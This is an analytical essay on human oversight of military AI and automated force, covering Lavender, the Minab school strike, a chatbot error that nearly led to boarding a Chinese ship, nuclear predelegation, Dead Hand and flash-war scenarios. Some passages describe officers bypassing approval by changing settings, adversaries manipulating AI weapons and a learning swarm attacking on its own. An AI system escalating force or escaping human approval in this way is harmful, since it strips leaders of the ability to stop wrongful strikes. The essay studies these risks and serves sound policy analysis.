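If officers follow the same curve, a half-day course on AI could make them worse at deciding what to approve by moving them from distrust to overconfidence. But Horowitz and Kahn tested the general public, and nobody's career or life depended on the answers. Real stakes may make officers more careful, though exhaustion may have the opposite effect.

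Deferring to a machine is sometimes the better choice. If software judges 95% of targets correctly and an officer working alone judges 85% correctly, always deferring to the software reduces the officer's errors from 15 in 100 targets to five. The officer can do better than the software only by recognising some of those five errors, which requires evidence that the software did not use.

### Lavender in Gaza

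The Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported in April 2024 that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups, and that officers had approved strikes on them after very little checking. The report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Lavender's existence is therefore not in dispute, but the magazine's account of how the army used it is still an allegation, although a detailed one from several people who said they had taken part.

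In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras (2026) quote one user who described spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human". Another said that 36,000 more targets were always waiting. According to *+972*, the main check was whether the target was a man. That check could reveal that a fighter's wife was carrying his phone, but not that the software had mistaken a policeman for a fighter. Keating cites a reported error rate as high as 10%. At that rate, 3,600 of the 36,000 targets would have been wrong.

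The officers had formal power to refuse a strike, but by their own account they lacked the time and independent information to use it. Nothing in the routine they described would have stopped a strike on a man marked by mistake. Their commanders could have stopped such strikes by requiring a longer check.

There was time for a longer check. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 36,000 names in 200 hours. At 18 minutes each, the length of the analysis in the earlier Maven example, 20 officers working round the clock would need about 22 days, in a war that lasted two years. A man's membership of an armed group usually changes more slowly than his location, so analysts could have checked membership well before anyone had to decide on a strike. The hurry came partly from a choice about how many people to strike in the first weeks.

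### The school at Minab

A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States hit the elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, with two cruise missiles on the first day of the war, killing 157 people, 123 of them children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Other counts run from 156 to at least 175. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war (Frankel, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, 2026). *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) reported in March that a US military inquiry blamed a "targeting error". Lawmakers demanded the full findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, when O'Connor (2026) published *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

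The explanation of the error comes from press reports and unnamed officials. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises an investigation by the *Los Angeles Times*. American records listed the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times after that without updating the database.

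Several people had a chance to prevent the strike.

| Who | What they could have done | What got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst in 2019 | Correct the record | The note never reached the target database |
| Later reviewers | Correct the record | Unknown |
| Vetting staff | Check the intelligence behind the target | This step is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone took it |
| The commander | Take the building off the list | Nobody had passed on the analyst's note |

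Maven's role is also unresolved. Keating considers outdated data the likely cause. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that AI helped with the targeting and a person made the final decision, but his view comes from outside the inquiry.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators get an "exceedingly small" window in which to review each target. That is a fair criticism of the campaign, but it explains less about Minab than it seems to, because the school could not move and the United States chose when to start the war. If each review took 18 minutes, 20 officers could have checked the first day's 1,000 targets in 15 hours, before the first missile was launched. But a longer look at the same database would have produced the same answer. The approvers needed a recent photograph or the analyst's note. Jack Shanahan, the retired general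 who once led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Bloomberg reported on 22 September that Palantir had since upgraded Maven so that the system re-examines the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target, according to Keating. The upgrade would not have saved the school if the software only reread the same outdated entry. The Decoder notes that some targeting experts propose comparing each target with public maps and sending any mismatch to a person. Such a check would give the approver independent information in seconds, so automation could make the approver more able to refuse in practice.

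The strike also raised the question of whether other records on the target list were out of date. If one record in 100 was as outdated as the school's, the first day's targets included about ten such sites. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), no rule required American forces to pause or to order an independent audit after causing grave civilian harm. A pause is most valuable when the same fault can affect many targets, as outdated records can.

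### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war because an AI chatbot had misidentified its cargo. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with secret intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials checked the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation.

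The whole account rests on four unnamed sources. The Pentagon did not comment to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately answer questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted. A boarding party that met no resistance and found ordinary cargo would have caused a serious diplomatic row, but not necessarily fighting.

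The analyst could have stopped the error at the start by checking the chatbot's answer against the manifest. Everyone who received the report could have asked where its claim came from. The officials who finally asked had three advantages over the Patriot crew: a cargo ship takes hours or days to get anywhere, they could examine the original intelligence, and the aircraft had crews who could turn back.

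The standard format probably made the error harder to catch. For example, if one in 100 suspicious ships carries nuclear parts, and a chatbot flags 90% of those ships and 5% of the rest, a flagged ship has about a 15% chance of carrying them. Rewriting the chatbot's answer as an official report leaves the chance at 15%, but a reader may take the report as confirmation. If a second, independent source with the same accuracy also flagged the ship, the chance would rise to about 77%. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a former air force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She said AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

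CNN found that the military had no single standard for verifying information from AI. The catch may therefore have depended on who happened to be on duty, so it is not clearly a success for human oversight.

### Whether people make fast systems worse

Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, think that rushed approval may be worse than no approval. Their title refers to an episode of the comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women must wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they hide the unwrapped chocolates in their mouths and hats. The supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolates have got past them and orders the belt to go faster.

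Hill and Gerras argue that in intense fighting, decisions will be needed faster than people can make them, and every delay will make the next recommendation more out of date. They therefore doubt the usual conclusion that people and AI should do better together than either would alone because each can do things the other can't. They expect officers to find ways to clear the backlog. An officer may approve recommendations in bundles without knowing what is in them, defer to the software without checking, or change its settings without permission, for instance so that fewer decisions need a person. In a system whose parts depend closely on one another, each of these shortcuts can cause failures elsewhere, while the supervisor may see only that everything is getting done.

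They add that an AI designed to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than a person whose software only gives advice. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people judged job applicants to be less human when told that an algorithm had selected them. An officer might see the people on a machine's list the same way, although rejecting a job applicant is very different from approving a strike.

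Hill and Gerras's description of how people cope is believable and fits the Lavender users' accounts, but not all of it supports their conclusion. If an officer approves everything after 20 seconds, removing the officer produces the same strikes, including the wrong ones, 20 seconds sooner. Deference therefore makes approval useless without making the decisions worse. Delays and secretly altered settings could make them worse, but Hill and Gerras cite no trial or battle in which they did. They also assume that nobody can slow the pace of decisions, which is true for a ship under missile attack but was not true of the school at Minab.

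Even a careless approver can help a leader stop a war. Suppose a president orders a halt at noon. If officers approve strikes one at a time, new strikes end as soon as they stop approving, even if none of them has ever caught an error. But if an officer approved a bundle of 500 targets at 11 o'clock, withholding further approval doesn't stop those strikes. Bundling therefore weakens the ability to halt more than hasty checking does, and so does changing a setting to let the software proceed without approval.

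In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), an infantry officer, draws on a mistake in combat to argue for human judgement. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit two of their own side. Ramos thinks AI might have prevented this by comparing the reports and flagging contradictions, but still opposes letting it make the decision. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that soldiers judge which by inferring intent from context, while software only compares patterns of pixels.

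The story is awkward for this argument because an experienced officer with good information and elite troops still got it wrong. The reports from the snipers and the gunners may have looked like two separate confirmations when both groups were reacting to the same movement. More people in the loop would have helped only if one of them had known where the other Rangers were. In 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. No AI was involved, and O'Connor recalls that investigators blamed overwhelmed people.

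Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little they could mistake for a target. Hill and Gerras concede that people working with AI will probably do well in some settings, and are pessimistic only about high-intensity war. The remaining disagreement is about fast fighting in places full of civilians, where an officer has the least time to judge and a machine may have the most trouble telling civilians from combatants.

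### Testing the approvers

Measurements could settle much of this disagreement. Leaving aside its value for halting a war, human approval does more good than harm when

e × c × w > (1 − e) × (r + d).

A share e of the recommendations are wrong, and the approver catches a share c of those. A wrong strike does w times as much harm as a right one does good. The approver mistakenly rejects a share r of the right recommendations, and a share d of the right targets escape during the check.

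The table uses invented values of 10% for e and 5% for r. It shows how many of the right targets can escape before approval does more harm than good.

| Wrong recommendations caught | Wrong strike equally important | Three times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 0.6% |
| 30% | None | 5% | 28% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 18% | 73% |

Hill and Gerras in effect predict the top row, where many targets escape. Ramos expects people to do much better than that on a crowded street. For fixed targets such as buildings, d is close to zero, so even a mediocre approver is worth having if wrong strikes matter more than right ones.

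An army could measure an approver's catch rate, c, by planting errors. Officers would review old recommendations, some deliberately wrong, with 20 seconds for each, then two minutes, then 18 minutes. Half the officers would also get recent images from outside the targeting system. Airports test their security staff similarly, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-rays of bags. If an approver's true catch rate were 70%, a hundred planted errors would measure it to within about nine percentage points. The ordinary rejection rate can't replace this test, because a very low rate could mean either that the software is excellent or that the officers aren't looking.

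Results from real wars are harder to interpret. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. This finding counts against the claim that AI by itself makes strikes safer, but we can learn little from it about the effect of approval, because the study did not compare strikes with and without human approval.

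Any such comparison requires someone to find out what each strike hit. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian casualties, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. For Minab, it would be useful to know who looked at the school's entry, for how long, and what else they could see. The Pentagon's inquiry may already have established these facts.

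## Giving up the power to stop in advance

An officer who has 20 seconds to check each strike loses most of the power to refuse one, even if nobody planned it. Governments also deliberately give up the power to stop, sometimes years before a war. They do this mainly because they want their forces to act even if the enemy has killed their leaders or cut them off, and because they want the enemy to believe threats that a sensible leader might not carry out.

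### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver described the control of nuclear weapons as a dilemma between "always" and "never". The weapons should always work when leaders want to use them, and never go off otherwise. Measures that serve one aim tend to harm the other. A lock that stops a rogue officer from launching may also stop a loyal one after the president has died. Narang (2020) notes that some countries can't risk having a force that would "fail impotent" in the worst case, and that they may loosen control as a crisis develops.

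Suppose a surprise attack has a 30% chance of killing or cutting off anyone who can order retaliation, and each such person has a 0.1% chance per year of deciding to use the weapons wrongly. A president could keep this power or share it with two generals who work elsewhere.

| Who can give the order | Chance that nobody can order retaliation | Chance of a wrongful order in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
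| The president alone | 30% | 3.9% |
| Any one of the three | 2.7% | 11.3% |
| Any two of the three, if they agree | 21.6% | about 0.01% |

Requiring two people to agree does better in both columns than relying on the president alone. It may still not be a way out of the dilemma, because the figures are calculated as if the three people's survival and mistakes were independent. If they are all watching the same faulty radar, the second person's agreement adds little protection.

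In an essay for HCSS, Giles David Arceneaux argues that countries endanger stability if they hand launch authority to lower-level commanders early in a crisis. That is also when leaders may most fear losing contact with their forces.

### Eisenhower's instructions

Advance authority is permission to use force, given before the situation arises. President Dwight Eisenhower gave it to senior American commanders in the 1950s, first for nuclear air defence and then more widely. Declassified papers in Burr (2001), *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, show that Eisenhower took great care over the wording. He worried that a commander might assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and wanted a senior Pentagon official to meet the commanders and make sure they understood the instructions the same way. The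 authority was to lapse as soon as anyone could reach the president or a successor.

The limits varied with the target. According to a 1964 summary for President Johnson, published by the National Security Archive, commanders could act without consulting the president only against threats such as incoming bombers or submarines about to fire. If Soviet forces attacked American troops abroad, a commander had to try to reach the president, but could use nuclear weapons against the attackers if the attempt failed or defeat was imminent. Commanders could not strike Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack. If the country was under attack and nobody could reach the president, the head of Strategic Air Command had instructions to strike the Soviet Union.

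Eisenhower's careful wording still left large risks. Burr points out that the instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces abroad, so a general in Europe who was losing a conventional war could have started a nuclear war to avoid defeat.

Another risk is that orders given in advance can treat silence as evidence of an attack. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, a heavily censored set of orders from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, required the admiral to try every means of communication. He could assume that the United States had been attacked only after he had established that communication was impossible.

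Silence is stronger evidence of an attack when communications rarely fail for other reasons. Suppose that on a tense day the chance of an attack is one in 10,000, and that half of all attacks would cut every link. If accidents cut every link on one day in 1,000, the chance that silence means an attack is only about 5%. If they do so on one day in 100,000, the chance is 83%. Making the admiral try every radio and cable was therefore a real safeguard, because accidents are less likely to cut all of them than just one.

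The Joint Chiefs also kept some ability to stop a retaliatory attack. They told the admiral to warn crewed retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before reaching their targets.

These papers are good evidence of what presidents authorised, but they can't show what a frightened general would have done. Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement after Eisenhower, and sources told the *Los Angeles Times* in 1998 that parts of it still existed.

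### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system nicknamed "Dead Hand", for the same purpose. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, sensors watched for the radiation, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If they detected one, the system checked whether its link to the leadership was still active. If it wasn't, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a junior official in a protected bunker.

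In this version a person still made the final decision, but the evidence is much weaker than the evidence about Eisenhower and comes largely from recollections. In *The Dead Hand*, Smith (2009) writes that the arms expert Bruce Blair revealed the first details in 1993, and that declassified interviews later showed some former Soviet officials doubted that the system was reliable or had ever been fully deployed. The interviews also raised the possibility that it could launch without any human approval.

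Podvig (2025) describes a similar problem with Soviet nuclear accidents, for which documentary evidence is "virtually nonexistent". Former officials may misremember, boast or protect old colleagues. It seems safe to believe that Soviet engineers developed such a system, but risky to rely on any one account of how much it could do on its own.

Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, two of the people who described Perimeter, said its designers wanted to restrain Soviet leaders, who could wait out a doubtful warning if retaliation was certain anyway. Their account comes from a *Wired* article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*.

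Giving up control over retaliation after an attack can give leaders more control before one, because it makes waiting less risky. Suppose a leader sees a warning like the one Petrov saw, and that a mistaken launch would be as bad as failing to answer a real attack. If waiting during a real attack creates a 60% chance of losing the power to retaliate, the leader should launch once the warning seems more than 62.5% likely to be real. If Perimeter cuts the risk of losing that power to 5%, the threshold for launching rises to about 95%.

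But this works only if the system doesn't make the mistake. RAND treats Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three main paths to an accidental nuclear war. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin nevertheless argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needs a dead hand of its own. Supporters of automation point to hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles, which leave leaders less time to respond. But having less time is also a reason to protect communications and weapons better, which doesn't add a new way to start a war.

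### The Kaiser's trains

Leaders can also lose the power to change course when their staff has prepared only one plan. On the afternoon of 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II signed the order to mobilise the German army. Germany's immediate quarrel was with Russia, but the war plan sent most of the army west to defeat France first. Soon afterwards, the German ambassador in London suggested by telegram that Britain might stay neutral, and keep France neutral, if Germany did not attack France. Wilhelm told the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east.

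Moltke refused and, by his own account, said that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and that changing a plan that had taken a year to prepare would produce a disorderly crowd without supplies. He also warned against marching east with a mobilised France behind him.

Wilhelm did manage to hold back the 16th Division by having an aide order it not to enter Luxembourg. In *The Guns of August* (1962), Barbara Tuchman describes how a small party had already seized a railway station there and then withdrew. Late that night a message from King George V made clear that the offer had been a misunderstanding, and Wilhelm let Moltke go ahead.

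Whether the turn east was impossible is still disputed. After the war General von Staabs, who had run the general staff's railway section, took Moltke's claim as an insult to the section and wrote a book to refute it. According to Tuchman, Staabs calculated that four of the seven armies could have reached the eastern front by 15 August, leaving three to face France. The general staff had also kept a separate plan for a large eastern deployment up to date until 1913.

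Both men had reputations to defend. Staabs's calculation is good evidence that the trains could have run east, but it doesn't show that the armies would have arrived with the supplies and orders they needed to fight. Moltke also used "impossible" for two different requests, to hold the army at the frontier and to send it east. The first was much easier, as the withdrawal of troops from Luxembourg showed. The staff had made the second far harder a year earlier when it stopped updating the eastern plan, probably thinking it was only saving work.

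### Winning by removing a choice

Moltke presented the lack of a choice as a misfortune. The American economist Thomas Schelling argued that it can be an advantage. In the usual illustration, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. One of them throws the steering wheel out of the window. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Both drivers would rather swerve than crash.
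2. Each knows this about the other, so neither fully believes the other's threat to drive on.
3. One driver becomes unable to swerve.
4. The other sees this, believes it and can still swerve.
5. Therefore the other driver swerves, because the only alternative is now a crash.

The driver without a wheel wins by giving up options, which would be foolish in almost any other situation. Some commanders burned their ships after landing for the same reason, so that both armies knew the landing force could not retreat.

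Schelling also described a less drastic version, the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government only has to make war likely enough to sway its opponent, not certain. Suppose it demands a strip of land that its neighbour values at 10 units, and the neighbour would lose 100 units in a war. If the neighbour is sure that giving way would prevent war, it should give way once it thinks refusing carries more than a 10% risk of war.

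Schwartz and Horowitz see automation as an extreme version of throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken. A leader who makes a public threat or puts missiles on alert still has to decide to launch, and the opponent may doubt that anyone would. A computer doesn't factor in the harm a war would do unless its programmers have designed it to.

### The promise to stop

In a game of chicken, a driver without a steering wheel can't swerve even after the other driver yields. This hardly matters, because the other car has moved out of the way. But a country that gives in to a threat is still within range of the same missiles, so it needs a reason to think they won't be fired anyway.

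That reason is assurance, a believable promise that force will stop, or not be used, if the opponent complies. Schelling knew that a threat needs such a promise, but Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that later scholars and governments paid too little attention to it. In Pauly's "assurance dilemma", making a threat more believable can make the promise less believable.

The neighbour's choice shows why. Giving way costs it the strip, plus the war if the attack comes anyway. It should therefore give way only if

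chance of attack if it refuses − chance of attack if it complies > value of the strip ÷ cost of war.

The right-hand side is still 10%. The table compares three threats, with invented numbers.

| Who controls the attack | Chance of attack if the neighbour refuses | Chance if it complies | Difference | What the neighbour should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader who may be bluffing | 8% | 1% | 7 points | Refuse |
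| A machine that reliably stands down | 90% | 5% | 85 points | Comply |
| A machine that nobody can stop | 90% | 85% | 5 points | Refuse |

The third threat is far more frightening than the first, but gives the neighbour even less reason to obey. Schelling's argument works for a machine that will certainly attack after a refusal and almost certainly hold back after compliance, but not for one that is out of control.

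Pauly lists several ways even a sincere government can lose control over whether to punish. In August 1757 the French general Montcalm agreed surrender terms with a British garrison of 2,300 men at Fort William Henry, in the colony of New York. Montcalm's Native allies had travelled hundreds of miles to fight, with plunder as their only pay, and felt cheated by the terms. They attacked the British as they left, causing dozens of casualties. Any British officer who heard about the attack had less reason to accept the next French offer.

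Pauly reports that American threats have succeeded between 18% and 31% of the time, depending on how scholars count. That is surprisingly low for such a strong country, but it doesn't prove that poor assurance is to blame. Some targets may have thought the threat was a bluff, and others may have found the demand too large. Pauly's detailed cases concern pressure on South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran over nuclear programmes, so applying the dilemma to autonomous weapons extends the theory.

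Leaders can also break a promise even when their forces would let them keep it. In 1975 Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes on Cambodia even after securing the release of an American ship's crew, partly to warn others. A machine has no such motive. If its owner could prove that it would stand down once the other side complied, that commitment might be more reliable than a politician's promise. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) mention in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that very advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments, both for cooperation and for coercion.

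Such a machine would have to recognise compliance. Sensors can detect whether aircraft have taken off, but they can't easily detect whether Iran has stopped supporting armed groups abroad, which was one of Trump's demands. Pauly advises governments to attach a separate punishment to each demand, so that meeting one demand brings some relief. This would also simplify the machine's task, since it would have to check only one demand for each punishment.

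A government also has to be able to stop its weapons after launching them. It cannot promise to call off drones that are already in the air and have no antenna to receive orders, like those over Zaporizhzhia. The longer such weapons can search for targets, the less reason an opponent has to give way today, since doing so would not stop them.

### Making an opponent believe in the machine

A driver in a game of chicken can show that he has given up control by throwing his steering wheel onto the road, but a government would find it much harder to show that a computer has launch authority. A government that claims to have given up control may have kept a hidden switch. It has good reason to keep one, since it would then have both a frightening threat and a way out. Its opponent can work this out too, and may call the bluff.

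A machine can't frighten an enemy who doesn't know it exists, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out in a 2009 post on Perimeter. The post's title borrowed a line from the film *Dr. Strangelove* about the folly of hiding a doomsday machine. Secrecy also helps distinguish the two reasons for giving up control. Eisenhower limited his instructions to a handful of commanders, and in 1964 Johnson publicly denied that any such authority existed, so neither could have expected the details to impress Moscow. The instructions make sense as a way to keep the force working. A secret Perimeter makes sense for the same reason or as a restraint on Soviet leaders.

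Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could make its claim more believable by demonstrating the system, announcing it publicly or telling the opponent privately. They also think partial belief may be enough. The earlier numbers support this for small demands, but much less for large ones. If the neighbour is unsure whether it faces the possibly bluffing leader or the machine that reliably stands down, it should give up the strip, worth 10 units, once it thinks there is about a 4% chance that the machine is real. If the demand is worth 50 units, it should hold out until it is 55% sure.

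### Testing automated nuclear threats

No government has openly used an automated nuclear threat in a crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with surveys in Britain. They first released the results as *Out of the Loop* (2025). Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, during which President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the invaders. In one version, people control the launch. In the other, Putin announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO attack. In both, British and American intelligence confirm that Putin has given the order. Russia was a reasonable choice because, unlike the United States and China, it has not pledged to keep nuclear decisions in human hands.

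The first survey also specified that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed this line from the later surveys because a real system might include an override.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely if NATO attacked? | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
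| Did it reduce support for attacking? | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it make accidental nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear effect |

Every survey offers some support for Schelling, but in different ways. Automation made the public find the threat more credible, though it clearly changed their willingness to fight only in the first survey. MPs did not find the automated threat more credible, but it made them less willing to fight. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought an unprecedented machine would be a good excuse for backing down.

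The first survey is also relevant to Pauly's objection, because it measured both chances in the neighbour's calculation. Automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use after defiance by about 12 points, and the perceived chance of accidental use without defiance by slightly more. The difference between the two hardly changed, so the threat should have been no more effective. Yet the share of people strongly opposed to attacking rose from 10.9% to 20%. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of accidents may encourage people to back down. That would make sense if people assumed Russia would switch the system off once NATO gave way, but Russia made no such promise in the scenario.

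Across the first survey, support for attacking was still between 42% and 47%, so automation was far from guaranteeing a win.

A survey can measure what people think of a threat in calm conditions, but ministers in a real crisis would consult advisers and allies and argue for several days. The MPs also read both versions, which may have encouraged them to look for a difference. Most importantly, the intelligence agencies in the story had already confirmed that the system was on. The surveys therefore tested the effect of a system that everyone believed was on, without testing how hard it would be to convince anyone of that.

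### Advance authority for a learning system

Perimeter followed fixed rules and Eisenhower's instructions went to people, but a government could now give advance authority to software that has learned from data how to judge a situation. In *The AI Commander Problem*, Johnson (2023) worries that such software could end up making decisions that change the course of a war, whether or not anyone intended it to.

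Johnson's summary for the European Leadership Network includes a fictional war over Taiwan in 2027. Underwater drones warn a swarm of Chinese drones that an American aircraft carrier is a threat. The swarm is low on battery and out of contact with its commanders, so the decision to attack falls to its software. After the attack cripples the carrier, the United States bombs a Chinese naval base that houses nuclear-armed submarines. China strikes American bases in Japan and Guam and detonates a nuclear weapon high above the sea near Hawaii.

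The software makes only the first of these decisions to escalate. People order the bombing and everything after it, and a human captain who had lost contact might also have attacked the carrier. The story is more convincing as an account of how much can depend on one decision by a weapon that has lost contact than as proof that software would decide worse than a person.

The comparison with Eisenhower's commanders makes the difference clearer.

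| Safeguard for the commanders | Equivalent for a learning system | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone only if there is no time or no way to reach the president | Check the link before acting | An enemy can jam it |
| Respond only to a major attack | Learn to tell a major attack from a minor clash | Few real examples to learn from |
| Lose the authority once the president is reachable | Stop when contact returns | The weapon needs a working receiver |
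| Meet a senior official to agree what the orders mean | Test the system in many situations | Nobody can test every situation |

Software may handle the third safeguard better than people, because a program can give up its authority as soon as a valid signal arrives, while a general who has just lost a city might not want to. The last safeguard is the hardest to copy. Eisenhower could rely on the commanders to recognize when an order made no sense in a situation he had not imagined, but a learning system may act unexpectedly in such a situation.

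*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), an essay from DKI APCSS, a Pentagon-run centre in Honolulu, argues that people's decisions under stress are hard to explain too, and that software can keep a better record of what it considered. It sees the ethical problem as software behaviour that may not be predictable enough. This seems right for authority given in advance, because a leader who gives it is relying on a prediction of how the software will behave.

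An enemy may also learn to exploit the system. Rendall and colleagues note that even the most advanced AI models are vulnerable to manipulation. A false distress signal alone might have sent Johnson's swarm towards the carrier. Officers can be tricked too, but a trick that works on one copy of a program will probably work on the others.

Johnson proposes limiting which decisions AI may make and setting strict rules for when it may make them. Those limits could follow the 1964 arrangement, which gave commanders the most freedom against bombers and submarines and the least over attacks on Soviet territory. A similar rule could let a drone that has lost contact finish an attack its commanders have approved, but not attack the forces of a country not yet in the war. In Johnson's story, the swarm would then not have attacked the carrier, though China would have lost some drones if the carrier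 really had been about to attack.

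## Escalation when both sides automate

In Johnson's story about Taiwan, software that had lost contact attacked an American carrier, and people made every decision after that. If American and Chinese software had been able to retaliate without human approval, the two countries could have been well into a war before either president heard about the first attack.

A flash war is a conflict that escalates through interacting automated systems faster than leaders can intervene. Price and colleagues trace the term to a 2017 paper from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research about the shrinking time between decision and action. Nobody knows of a real flash war, so the evidence consists of arguments, analogies and simulations.

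| Kind of war | How it starts | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate surprise attack | One government wants a war and strikes without warning | Stronger defences or a believable threat of retaliation |
| Accidental war | A fault or an unauthorised act, such as a false missile alarm that leaders believe | Finding the fault in time |
| Ordinary escalation | Leaders raise the stakes one step at a time and can think about each step | A leader who decides differently |
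| Flash war | Each side's systems respond to the other's faster than leaders can follow | Slowing the exchange |

A flash war can start from a false alarm, but it can also start when both sides' software works exactly as its designers intended. Engineers who inspected either system alone might find nothing wrong with it.

### How precautions turn into a spiral

Suppose country A's software detects that some of country B's warships have left port early. It moves A's missile launchers out of their barracks, where a first strike could destroy them. The move is only a precaution, but a country preparing to attack would do the same. B's software therefore disperses B's aircraft, and A's software classifies this as confirmation that B is preparing for war. The political scientist Robert Jervis described similar spirals between human governments in the 1970s.

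Software can overestimate the risk of attack if it counts the enemy's reactions to its own side's moves as fresh evidence. Suppose A's software starts with a 5% estimate that B is about to attack, and that countries disperse their aircraft before 90% of attacks but also in 20% of tense periods that end peacefully. If B disperses its aircraft, the estimate should rise to 19%. A then raises its alert level, and B fuels its missiles. If the software treats this as a second independent sign of the same strength, its estimate rises to 52%, and a third such sign raises it to 83%. But if B fuelled its missiles because of A's alert, it would have done so whether or not it planned to attack, so the estimate should have stayed at about 19%.

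Human analysts also make this mistake, but more slowly. If software replies every five minutes and each reply is 20% stronger than the move it answers, twelve replies in an hour make the confrontation about nine times as intense. Staff officers who need six hours for each reply would not yet have sent their first. Speed can also calm a confrontation. If each reply is 10% weaker than the last, the same hour cuts the intensity by 72%.

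In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed a harmless case of automated escalation between two booksellers on Amazon. One seller's program priced a textbook about flies at 1.27 times the other seller's price, while the other's program set its price slightly below the first. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, until the book cost more than $23 million. The programs changed prices only about once a day, so the sellers had plenty of time to intervene, but apparently neither was checking the prices.

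### From a sunken ship to nuclear war

The fictional war in the 2018 article by Price and colleagues follows the same pattern. Neither of its two advisory systems, the American EARS and the Chinese AMAS, is allowed to authorise lethal force.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:35 | A Vietnamese fishing boat collides with a Chinese ship carrying secret weapons, and the ship sinks |
| 04:45 | An American carrier group enters the region |
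| 04:47 | EARS warns of Chinese cyber intrusions, satellite manoeuvres and military logistics starting up |
| 05:05 | AMAS reports a rise in messages between American headquarters |
| 05:15 | American leaders order a show of force, as EARS recommends |
| 05:20 | Chinese leaders order a limited strike on American, Vietnamese and Philippine bases, as AMAS recommends |
| 05:20:07 | EARS reports that missiles will hit the Philippines in 73 seconds and recommends a limited nuclear strike |
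| By 06:24 | The nuclear exchange is over and millions of people are dead |

Although people approved every attack, the Chinese preparations that set off EARS at 04:47 did not need human approval. To gain an advantage, China had connected AMAS directly to its logistics, cyber, space and energy systems. Because these systems were not lethal, they could raise their own readiness. A rule that requires human approval only for lethal force doesn't cover steps that look harmless but can make an enemy expect an attack.

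American messages rose at 05:05 because the Americans were discussing what to do about the warning from EARS. AMAS detected the discussion and reported it to Chinese leaders, so even the Americans' deliberation gave China something to react to.

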